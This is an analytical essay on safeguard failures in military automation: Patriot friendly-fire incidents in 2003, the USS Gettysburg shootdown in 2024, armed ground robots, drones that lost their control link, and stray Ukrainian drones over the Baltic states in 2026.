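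*Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), a post on *Wired* magazine's defence blog, Danger Room, quotes Cynthia Black, a spokesperson for the manufacturer, Foster-Miller. She described three uncommanded movements by the SWORDS robot, all before its safety certification in 2006. One involved a loose wire, and the company then added redundant wiring to every circuit. In another, a soldered connection broke, so the company began soldering everything twice. The third occurred during a test on a 45-degree slope. After two and a half hours the motor began to overheat, and the robot switched it off and slid back down the hill.

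The slide resembles the case of the unmanned boat that spun in circles. The shut-off protected the motor as intended but left the vehicle moving with nobody in control. A brake that engages whenever the motor loses power could have held the robot if its tracks gripped the slope, so Gizmodo's comment that there was not much anyone could do about the slide seems too pessimistic.

Foster-Miller also changed the controls. The blogger jjwiseman (2007) quotes a news report that earlier machines sometimes spun out of control, and that a weak signal could delay an order by up to eight seconds. The Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* gives the robot's top speed as about 4 miles an hour, at which it would travel 14 metres in eight seconds. The modified robot ignored any command that did not arrive promptly. It also had a kill switch, and could fire only after a three-part arming process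 with physical and electronic safeties.

Ignoring late commands makes sense for an order to move or shoot, because the situation may have changed since the operator gave it. But an order to stop is usually worth obeying however late it arrives, and the report doesn't mention whether the robot did so. If the kill switch only cuts the power, using it on a steep slope would let the robot slide, as it did when its motor overheated.

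### How the story grew

At a robotics conference in April 2008, someone asked Kevin Fahey, the Army's program executive officer for ground forces, what had happened to SWORDS. He replied that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move", and confirmed that the robots had never fired when they were not supposed to. The magazine *Popular Mechanics* took this to mean that the robots had swung in the wrong direction and that the Army had withdrawn them from Iraq. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) went further and reported that a robot had apparently tried to aim at the soldiers around it. In the quoted remarks, Fahey did not say where the gun pointed.

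Fahey then told Danger Room that SWORDS was still deployed, and Black called the whole story "an urban legend". Black's denial went too far, since she confirmed three uncommanded movements in the same reply. She did not specify whether the two electrical faults had moved the gun or the whole vehicle. Foster-Miller and its parent company, Qinetiq, had refused interview requests from *Popular Mechanics*, according to a clarification reproduced by the blog opswarfare (2008). The available evidence supports Fahey's remark that a gun moved without a command, but not the claim that one aimed at American troops.

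The robots were still in Iraq, but Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, said senior Army leaders had placed them in fixed positions behind sandbags because they were uncomfortable, for safety reasons, about sending them on combat missions. A stationary robot cannot roll into friendly soldiers, and people nearby can learn which area its gun covers. Quinn objected that if the robots weren't allowed to move, the Army might as well use guns on tripods. He said the Army had not yet worked out tactics for armed ground robots and could not do so until it had enough of them to train with.

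## Patriot in 2003 and the human operator as safeguard

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of Patriot, an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and other missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft. These crews had working controls, unlike the crew at Lohatla, who had lost control of their gun before it killed anyone. In March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado bomber and killed the pilot and navigator. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

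Patriot is a manned system with its crew on site, but its computer can run an engagement almost alone. The crew's job is therefore much like that of an armed drone's distant supervisor, who must notice a mistake and stop it in time.

### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station where operators watch a screen. The computer follows each object the radar detects as a "track" and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's own transmissions. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer compares an object's flight profile and other characteristics with criteria that programmers set in advance. One criterion is whether the object answers an IFF signal.

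In an IFF exchange, the battery sends a signal and the transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used several kinds of code, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is poor evidence that it is hostile, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder replies.

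John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence systems, including Patriot, for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps with the engagement but fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop".

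Before launch, the crew can check the computer's classification against other information and refuse or halt the engagement. They can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that once the crew have selected it, they have few ways to influence the computer's decisions.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where mistaken identity is much more likely. Hawley's studies before Patriot entered service in 1984 suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it.

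### The loss of the Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. It had just begun its descent when the missile struck it at about 18,000 feet. An RAF Board of Inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarised, examined each safeguard that should have protected it.

The aircraft's IFF transponder was the earliest of these. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and an RAF missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft had logged no fault. But the Board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any interrogation during the mission. It thought a power supply failure was the most likely cause, and found that some such failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew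 about the fault.

At the battery, the Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Loading them would not have helped if the power failure in the aircraft disabled the whole transponder, because Mode 1 would have failed along with Mode 4.

The classification rules also failed. They described anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. They also depended on IFF. The lack of a reply was one of the criteria, so the broken transponder contributed to the wrong classification, which a Mode 4 reply would have prevented.

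A headquarters with a wider view of the airspace might have caught the error. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery, not its computer, was working on its own. It thought a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also suspected that the missing equipment had made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

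The crew's judgement was the only safeguard left. Their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and nothing on the screen indicated that it wasn't.

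US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that American investigators attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British Board also accepted that the crew had followed their rules, but five of its eight contributory factors concerned how the Army had programmed, equipped, trained or instructed Patriot units. The Board's broader account is more useful for prevention because transponders will sometimes fail, and the other safeguards exist partly to prevent a misidentification when they do.

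The head of RAF Strike Command added two remedies for IFF failures that trigger no warning. Every aircraft should exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning should respond to every type of IFF failure. With either in place, the crew could have learned that they needed the procedure for aircraft without IFF, though the Board found the instructions for flying without it misleading.

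### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before a Patriot battery fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby. No missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts Central Command's summary of what followed. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for them and the unit they were defending, and each report made everyone more confident in the others.

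Hawley writes that the tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Returning the launchers to ready therefore removed the only thing preventing an engagement, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

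The Washington Post instead reported that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version. An order to prepare may have had the same effect on the equipment as an order to fire, even if the two sounded different to the people involved.

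The sources also disagree about what the radars detected. According to Central Command, the operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley says electromagnetic interference created a track where there was no object. The Patriot interceptor, a new type called PAC-3 with its own seeker, searched for the supposed missile near the end of its flight and found the F/A-18 instead.

How the safeguards failed depends on what the batteries were tracking. If it was the aircraft, IFF should have identified it but did not. If it was a ghost, there was no transponder to interrogate, and even perfect IFF could not have corrected the classification. The second battery's report would also have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference or software could have misled both radars.

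The command centre, which was supposed to be the next check, failed because its staff accepted the reports and then misunderstood the standby arrangement. Putting the launchers on standby appeared to separate arming from firing, as the Pentagon's safety engineers want. In automatic mode, however, a single order to arm the battery also fired it, although the same order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode.

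After the launch, the crew could still have aborted the missile. An Army board of inquiry decided that the evidence available at the time justified an abort, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight bias. A Central Command spokeswoman later told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

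The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war as a whole and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, succeeding against eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so friendly flights outnumbered those missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

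At that ratio, a large share of the alarms from even a very accurate classifier are false. Suppose it wrongly labels 1 friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile and recognises every real missile. Suppose also that an operator checks each alarm, correctly rejects 90% of the false ones, and mistakenly rejects 5% of the real ones. The table applies these invented rates to the war in Iraq and to an imagined heavy missile attack.

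| | Iraq, 2003 | Heavy missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 1,000 |
| Enemy missiles | 9 | 100 |
| False alarms | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of all alarms that are false | 31% | 0.1% |
| Friendly aircraft the operator saves | 3.7 | 0.09 |
| Enemy missiles the operator lets through | 0.45 | 5 |

Under these assumptions, an operator who checks every alarm helps in the conditions of 2003 but does harm in the heavy attack. The real figures for 2003 were similar in one respect, since two of the Patriot crews' 11 engagements (18%) were mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft.

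The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. It thought this design was necessary for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq. It recommended more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training.

The Board also criticised the information operators had. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the members were puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it. They also criticised the lack of connections that would let Patriot, radar aircraft and warships share and match their tracks, which planners tended to assume they already did. More control would be of limited use to a crew with no other information to check the screen against. The Board therefore also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, which would give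 some protection even when IFF failed.

Hawley says the Air Force responded to the second shootdown by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, so the decision largely removed Patriot from the war. This had no serious consequences because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

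### Why the crews trusted the machine

Hawley was not surprised by the accidents. His 1992 working paper on automated air defence had warned against trusting automatic mode. A warrant officer who helped lead the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's laboratory then carried out an assessment for him and identified unwarranted reliance on the automation as a major contributor to the accidents. Hawley calls this automation misuse. Automation bias, a closely related term, is a tendency to accept a machine's output without adequately checking it against other evidence.

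The Army had encouraged this reliance. After 1991 it used less experienced Patriot crews and shortened their training, on the common assumption that a more automated system needs less skill. Hawley argues that it often needs more. To judge whether the computer is wrong, an operator has to understand how it classifies tracks, where it tends to fail, and what else is happening in the air. Patriot crews instead practised set responses to what the screen showed, which did little to prepare them for cases where the display was wrong.

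Supervising an automated system also makes it harder to take over. People who watch a system that nearly always works become less attentive and lose track of the situation. When something unusual happens, they need time to work out what it is before they can act. Hawley doubts that training can fully solve this, and says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. US law had long required "positive human control" of some missile defences, but he says that in practice developers and users thought a person at the control station was enough.

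Hawley's evidence comes from long observation and a few accidents. He does not report how often crews correctly overruled the computer, so his account is better at explaining how supervision failed in 2003 than at showing how often it fails. He also has a personal interest in showing that the Army should have listened to him. The strongest support for his view comes from later operational tests, which, unlike the accidents, were not selected for their bad outcomes. Errors like those of 2003 continued to occur in these tests, especially when events departed from the script.

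The Army accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and used cases like those in Iraq to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. Hawley wants crews to learn when to trust the system by gaining experience with difficult cases. He accepts that too little trust can also be dangerous, because a large missile attack would overwhelm a crew that insists on checking everything.

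### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea. The ship was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's group, which was under attack by drones and cruise missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation, the ship's crew mistook the aircraft for a Houthi anti-ship missile as it approached the carrier to land. The two people aboard saw the cruiser's missile turn towards them and ejected, and rescuers recovered them.

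A second F/A-18 was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the first aircraft explode, and then saw Gettysburg launch another missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

Unlike the tactical director in 2003, the ship's captain made a deliberate decision to shoot. The investigators concluded that this decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation, partly because of earlier decisions beyond his control, and that his team could not help him regain a clear understanding.

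The safeguards failed in ways that resemble the loss of the Tornado in 2003, except that the unnoticed fault was on the ship instead of in the aircraft. Gettysburg's IFF had been intermittently faulty during the deployment, but the people on watch did not know that it wasn't working at the time. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had repeatedly dropped out in the preceding days and hours. The crew had reduced their main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

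Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strike on Yemen. The Navy criticised the lack of "forceful backup", meaning people aboard did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that by the time commanders saw the danger, it was too late to prevent the loss by calling "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for a possible friendly-fire incident.

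A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships besides Gettysburg. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting the faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system, and has started 15 training initiatives. The shared software fault is a common-cause failure at fleet scale, because several ships watching the same aircraft could all fail to recognise it.

### When operators held fire

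Accident reports give a biased picture of human operators because a correct decision not to fire causes no accident to investigate. Gettysburg's crew apparently made one such decision that night, when it targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire, according to a Business Insider account of the investigation.

False tracks were common on Patriot screens in 2003. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who later investigated White's death in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), was in a command post during one apparent attack. In an account preserved by the AI Incident Database, he recalls operators staring at their screens when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" Riggs says that some of the supposed missiles in the war were friendly aircraft and others did not exist. It is impossible to know whether the crew would have fired without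 the warning, which came from an equipment expert who was not part of the crew.

These cases support the argument in Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that requiring a person to approve each engagement creates a natural fail-safe, but they do not show how reliable it is. To measure its reliability, investigators would have to count the false alarms crews rejected, the false alarms they acted on, and any real threats they rejected by mistake.

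### Control before the trigger

Larry Lewis, who had briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot, argued in a 2018 study for the research organisation CNA that governments pay too much attention to the final decision to fire. He wrote for diplomats discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, many of whom saw human control over the trigger as the main safeguard.

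Lewis points out that people often misidentify targets even when no automation is involved. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties during the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003.

Lewis found more promise in making decisions earlier, when people have more time. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan planned operations with more attention to civilians, for example by first observing normal daily life in an area. His analysis suggests that these measures reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. He wants human control throughout the targeting process, together with testing and limits on where and how forces use a weapon.

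The Tornado case fits this argument well. In the one minute the crew had to decide, almost everything favoured firing. In the days and weeks before, other people could have narrowed the classification criteria, loaded the Mode 1 codes, routed returning aircraft away from the batteries, or withheld the authority to fire until the communications equipment arrived. None of these measures required anyone to judge within a minute whether the computer was wrong. But narrower criteria could miss a missile that nobody knew Iraq had, and an enemy who discovers a safe corridor can fly down it.

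Earlier control cannot replace the final check, though, because plans and equipment fail too. Commanders tried to add control in advance with the standby order after the Tornado, but this failed because the person giving the next order did not understand its effect.

Lewis's findings also come mainly from ground warfare. He suggests that air defence could be a suitable place to start with autonomous weapons because it is one of the settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify. That may be true of civilians in some airspace, but friendly aircrews were common in Iraq and the Red Sea, and they were hard to identify because IFF was broken.

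## Unmanned aircraft that lost their control link

The operators of an unmanned aircraft control it through a radio or satellite link. If the link fails, they have to rely on instructions stored in the aircraft before take-off, whereas a Patriot crew sits beside its equipment and can at least try to correct a mistake. The aircraft also has to keep flying until it lands or crashes. A boat that loses contact can stop, although US Navy tests in 2025 showed that stopping has its own dangers.

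### How a lost-link procedure works

*RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a US military document, describes what the Shadow, a small surveillance drone, does when it loses its control link. After the link has been down for 15 seconds, the aircraft flies directly to a stored location, the "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point", and circles there while its crew try to reconnect. If an hour passes without contact, the flight termination system stops the engine and opens a parachute.

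The 15-second wait keeps the fail-safe from triggering when the radio link drops out for a moment and recovers. The Shadow covers about a third of a mile in that time at 80 miles an hour. The aircraft also has to recognise that the link has failed. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA paper, assumes that an aircraft starts its routine only after its own systems have confirmed the loss.

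The two directions of a control link can fail separately, so operators may be unable to confirm what an aircraft is doing. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009), an MQ-1 Predator, a type of armed drone, lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the ground, on 13 May 2009. The Predator never came back, and nobody located a crash site. An aircraft that loses only its return link may still receive its operators' signal, in which case nothing would trigger its lost-link procedure, even though the operators could no longer see what it was doing.

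The flight to the holding point depends on working navigation, a correct stored position and a path clear of hills and masts. The Shadow flies there at 2,000 feet above the ground, or at its mission altitude if that is lower. Its crew load the procedure into the flight plan before launch, so a mistake in loading it can go unnoticed until the link fails.

Circling gives the crew time to repair the link if the aircraft has enough fuel. The Shadow can fly for eight or nine hours, according to the Associated Press (2017). If the link fails near the end of a flight, the aircraft may run out of fuel before the hour is up.

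Termination relies on the ground below the ditch point still being empty. The system engages only between 500 and 2,000 feet. The lower limit is presumably there because the parachute needs time to open, and the upper limit perhaps because the wind could carry the aircraft a long way. These limits make the descent more predictable, but they could also block termination if the aircraft strays outside them.

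Larger drones that lose their control link usually try to fly home and land. Air traffic controllers need to know the plan so they can move other aircraft out of the way. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, part of the US aviation regulator's order for controllers, lists the plan's minimum contents: the route, the altitudes, the places to circle, the communications procedures, and points for ending the flight if recovery is not feasible. If the aircraft deviates from the plan, controllers treat it as an emergency. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* warns that manufacturers and operators use different procedures, which makes it harder for controllers to predict what an aircraft will do.

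If a Shadow flies away instead of following its lost-link procedure, its crew can only warn others. Their instructions are to report its last known position, altitude and direction, and how much flying time its fuel allows. The flying time limits how far the aircraft can go, so a Shadow with eight hours left at 75 miles an hour could come down anywhere within 600 miles.

### An armed Reaper near the Tajik border

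On 13 September 2009, an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, was on a combat mission over Afghanistan when its operators lost "positive control". Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* explains this term as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands. U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009) reports that the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so a manned aircraft brought it down in a remote area. It hit a mountainside, and there were no reports of civilian injuries or damage.

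Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010), citing leaked Pentagon documents examined by the New York Times, reported that the operators had tried repeatedly to regain control. As a last resort, an F-15E fighter flew from Bagram Airfield and hit the Reaper with a missile before it could enter Tajikistan. US policy limits the targets a weapon may attack after losing its link, but that doesn't stop a disconnected aircraft from carrying live weapons across a border.

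A Reaper normally flies home along a stored route when it loses contact. The Air Force has not publicly explained why this one did not. It may not have detected the loss, its stored route may have been wrong, or a fault in its navigation or flight controls may have kept it from following the route. The Air Force promised that a board would investigate, and its spokesman declined to speculate.

Official reports on similar losses are not much more informative. A Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact on 20 April 2009 and crashed without returning to base, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). The Reaper was therefore at least the third American drone in five months that failed to return after a link failure, counting this Predator and the one lost in May. The U.S. Air Force investigator attributed the loss of another Predator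 in September 2017 to a lost link and a failure to restore it "for unknown reasons". Searchers had not found the wreckage. After a link fails, much of the evidence about what happened next exists only on board, and investigators may never recover it.

As with the Patriot crews, accident reports leave out the successes, so they cannot show how reliable lost-link procedures are.

### A helicopter flying towards Washington

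The US Navy's MQ-8B Fire Scout is an unmanned helicopter with a maximum weight of 3,150 pounds. On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with one about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland, according to FlightGlobal. A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said a program should have brought the aircraft straight back to the airfield to land. Instead, the aircraft flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington.

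The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reported that a user's action had also contributed.

The operators regained control by switching to a second ground control station, which was unaffected by whatever had disabled the first. This suggests that the helicopter could still receive commands and that at least part of the communication problem was on the ground.

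IEEE Spectrum reports that the helicopter was without control for about 30 minutes and that fighters nearly took off to intercept it. If it covered its 23 miles in those 30 minutes, it averaged 46 miles an hour. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* places it about 40 miles from Washington, so at that speed it could have reached the city in a little under an hour.

The people most directly at risk were those below its path and in other aircraft. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* gives its height as 2,000 feet and mentions no reported conflicts with manned traffic. The Navy had told the FAA that the helicopter was its own. After regaining control, the operators landed the helicopter at Webster Field, near Patuxent River, and the Navy restricted Fire Scout flights while it dealt with the software.

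### From Arizona to Colorado

On 31 January 2017, soldiers launched a Shadow drone from Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona at 5:16 p.m. and lost contact almost immediately, according to DSIAC's *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree* (2017). One of the drone's preset responses was to return to the launch site. A search found nothing, and Army Times reports that the Army concluded the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated in the area. Nine days later, a hiker found it in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, 623 miles away and missing a wing.

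If the Shadow flew for its full eight or nine hours, its average speed was between 69 and 78 miles an hour. It may well have flown until it ran out of fuel. The procedure for the older RQ-7B would have ended the flight after little more than an hour. That procedure also allows automatic termination if the aircraft leaves its area and the operator cannot intervene.

Fortune (2017) reports that the drone must have climbed above 12,000 feet to clear several mountain ranges. If the drone, an RQ-7Bv2, had the same altitude limits as the older version, its parachute could not have opened more than 2,000 feet above the ground. The limits could then have blocked termination for much of the flight, though they would not explain why the aircraft left Arizona. KGUN 9's *Fort Huachuca finds missing drone in Colorado* reported that the Army was still investigating the lost connection, and none of the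 press reports from 2017 gives a cause.

Nobody was hurt, but a 450-pound aircraft had flown several hundred miles through airspace used by others, mostly in darkness. Applying the Pentagon engineers' rule of presuming a system unsafe would have meant assuming the drone was still flying until its fuel must have run out, and warning controllers in every direction it could have taken.

The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017) quotes Paul Scharre, who compared the drone with a soldier lost on a navigation exercise: "He's not going to keep going and wander into Colorado." A lost soldier notices that the landscape is wrong and stops to ask for help, but a drone can do something similar only if its designers have given it a way to detect the error. The article also mentions a Shadow drone that went out of control in 2009 and crashed into a political party's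 offices in Mosul, Iraq, without hurting anyone.

### The Russian S-70 over Ukraine

The S-70 Okhotnik is an experimental Russian combat drone about the size of a fighter. It weighs over 20 tonnes, roughly a hundred times as much as a Shadow. On 5 October 2024, one flew over the front line near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine, and a Russian fighter shot it down with a short-range missile, according to The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024). Video showed the two aircraft close together. The fighter was probably a Su-57, but Janes could not confirm this from the footage.

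Neither government officially explained the incident at the time. Unnamed Russian defence officials quoted by Janes said the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and its escort had destroyed it for safety reasons. Analysts cited in the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* thought the Russians had lost control of it, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. There is no public information on what the S-70 should have done after losing contact, so it is impossible to tell whether a lost-link routine failed or never started.

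The BBC suggests that the fighter's pilot may have tried to restore contact and then destroyed the drone to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Ukrainian forces still recovered large, fairly intact pieces. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east*, which at first reported the drone as a manned aircraft, describes photographs of the burnt wreckage on a house that had caught fire.

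### Shooting down one's own aircraft

A fighter or a ground-based missile can shoot down an aircraft that has not responded to any command, because neither depends on the aircraft's software, radio link or power supply. But someone has to know where the aircraft is, the weapon has to reach it in time, and the wreckage has to fall where it will not hurt anyone.

A drone 150 kilometres from a border and flying towards it at 300 kilometres an hour will cross in 30 minutes. Suppose the operators spend the first 10 minutes trying to reconnect before they request a fighter. The fighter needs 5 minutes to take off and about 13 minutes to cover 200 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour, which leaves the pilot about 2 minutes to identify the drone, check the ground below and fire. If the operators had requested the fighter at the start, the pilot would have about 12 minutes.

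A commander can send a fighter early and still delay the decision to shoot. The Fire Scout's operators regained control after half an hour, so a pilot who had fired after 20 minutes would have destroyed the helicopter needlessly. The Reaper's operators tried repeatedly to regain control and failed. A commander cannot know at the time which of these cases he is in, so it makes sense to hold fire until the aircraft is close to a border or a town, provided the fighter is already in position.

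Waiting also leaves fewer places where the aircraft can be shot down safely. The Reaper came down in remote mountains. The S-70's escort was already beside it, but the pilot didn't fire until the drone was over enemy territory with houses below. If he had shot it down before it crossed the front line, the Russians could have kept the wreckage, though it might still have fallen on someone.

### Attack drones that strayed into NATO countries

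In 2026, Ukraine attacked Russian ports on the Baltic Sea with long-range drones, some of which came down in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Unlike the four aircraft described above, these drones are built to crash into a target. They follow a stored route, so they depend more on satellite navigation than on a control link. Jamming blocks the satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that give a wrong position.

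Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) describes the first cluster of incidents. On the night of 23 March, a drone crashed in Lithuania after flying over Belarus. Early on 25 March, one exploded in Latvia's Krāslava region, and about an hour later another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. Nobody was hurt, and the impact did not affect the station's output.

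Finland has reached the clearest official findings. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that the police and border guard traced four drones found in March and April to Ukraine and concluded that nobody had aimed them at Finland. The investigators attributed the navigation errors to strong jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland and to the weather. All four drones carried explosives, but only one exploded when it fell. One of the others, found near Kouvola, was an AN196 with a 6.7-metre wingspan, according to Reuters' *Police* (2026), and the authorities destroyed its warhead in a controlled explosion.

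If the three drones that did not explode had self-destruct devices meant to detonate their warheads, those devices failed. The fourth drone exploded, but its warhead may have gone off on impact, so the explosion is not evidence that a self-destruct device worked.

Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that Estonian prosecutors closed the case in October without establishing the drone's origin, although the head of Estonia's security service had described it as Ukrainian in March. The explosion had left too little to examine. The prosecutors found no grounds to think it was a deliberate attack on Estonia.

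Two drones crashed at a fuel depot in Rēzekne, Latvia, on 7 May. They damaged four empty tanks, according to ERR News' *Ukraine weighs sending security experts to Baltics over drone incidents* (2026). The defence minister resigned over the incident, and the government fell within days. An internal review found shortcomings in the armed forces' response, but LETA's *V lotyšských ozbrojených silách za incident s dronem nebude nikdo potrestán* (2026) reports that the review is classified and that nobody faced disciplinary action.

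Ukrainian officials accuse Russia of deliberately steering the drones into NATO countries. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian official who said Russia was doing this by spoofing. But a small navigation error could also have taken the drones there. Some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and over that distance a constant heading error of 3 degrees puts a drone 52 kilometres off course. Auvere is less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night.

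Martin Herem, who later became Estonia's defence minister, gave a fuller count in December. According to ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026), 39 drones had entered Estonian airspace on 12 days, and six had come down there. Herem said the possible causes included mistakes or technical faults in setting the route, Russian jamming, and physical damage from Russian air defences. One drone had crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia on 11 November, and nobody could explain its course. Herem pointed out that thousands of drones had attacked targets near Estonia in that time, which made it unlikely that Ukraine was deliberately using Estonian airspace. The small share of strays suggests that Russia cannot redirect drones at will, though it does not rule out a few deliberate cases.

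### Why interception does not scale

Ukraine cannot send fighters over Russia or Estonia to shoot down a stray drone. The country it has entered has to do it, usually with much less warning than there was with the Reaper in 2009.

Conditions for intercepting a drone were unusually good on 19 May. Japan Today's *Ukrainian drone shot down by NATO jet over Estonia* reports that the Estonian military was already watching the drone before it crossed from Russia at around noon. A Romanian F-16 was in the air on a training flight, and its pilot destroyed the drone with one missile at 12:14 p.m. In June, French fighters shot down another over Latvia. Poland had also shot down Russian drones in 2025, when they entered its airspace during an attack on Ukraine.

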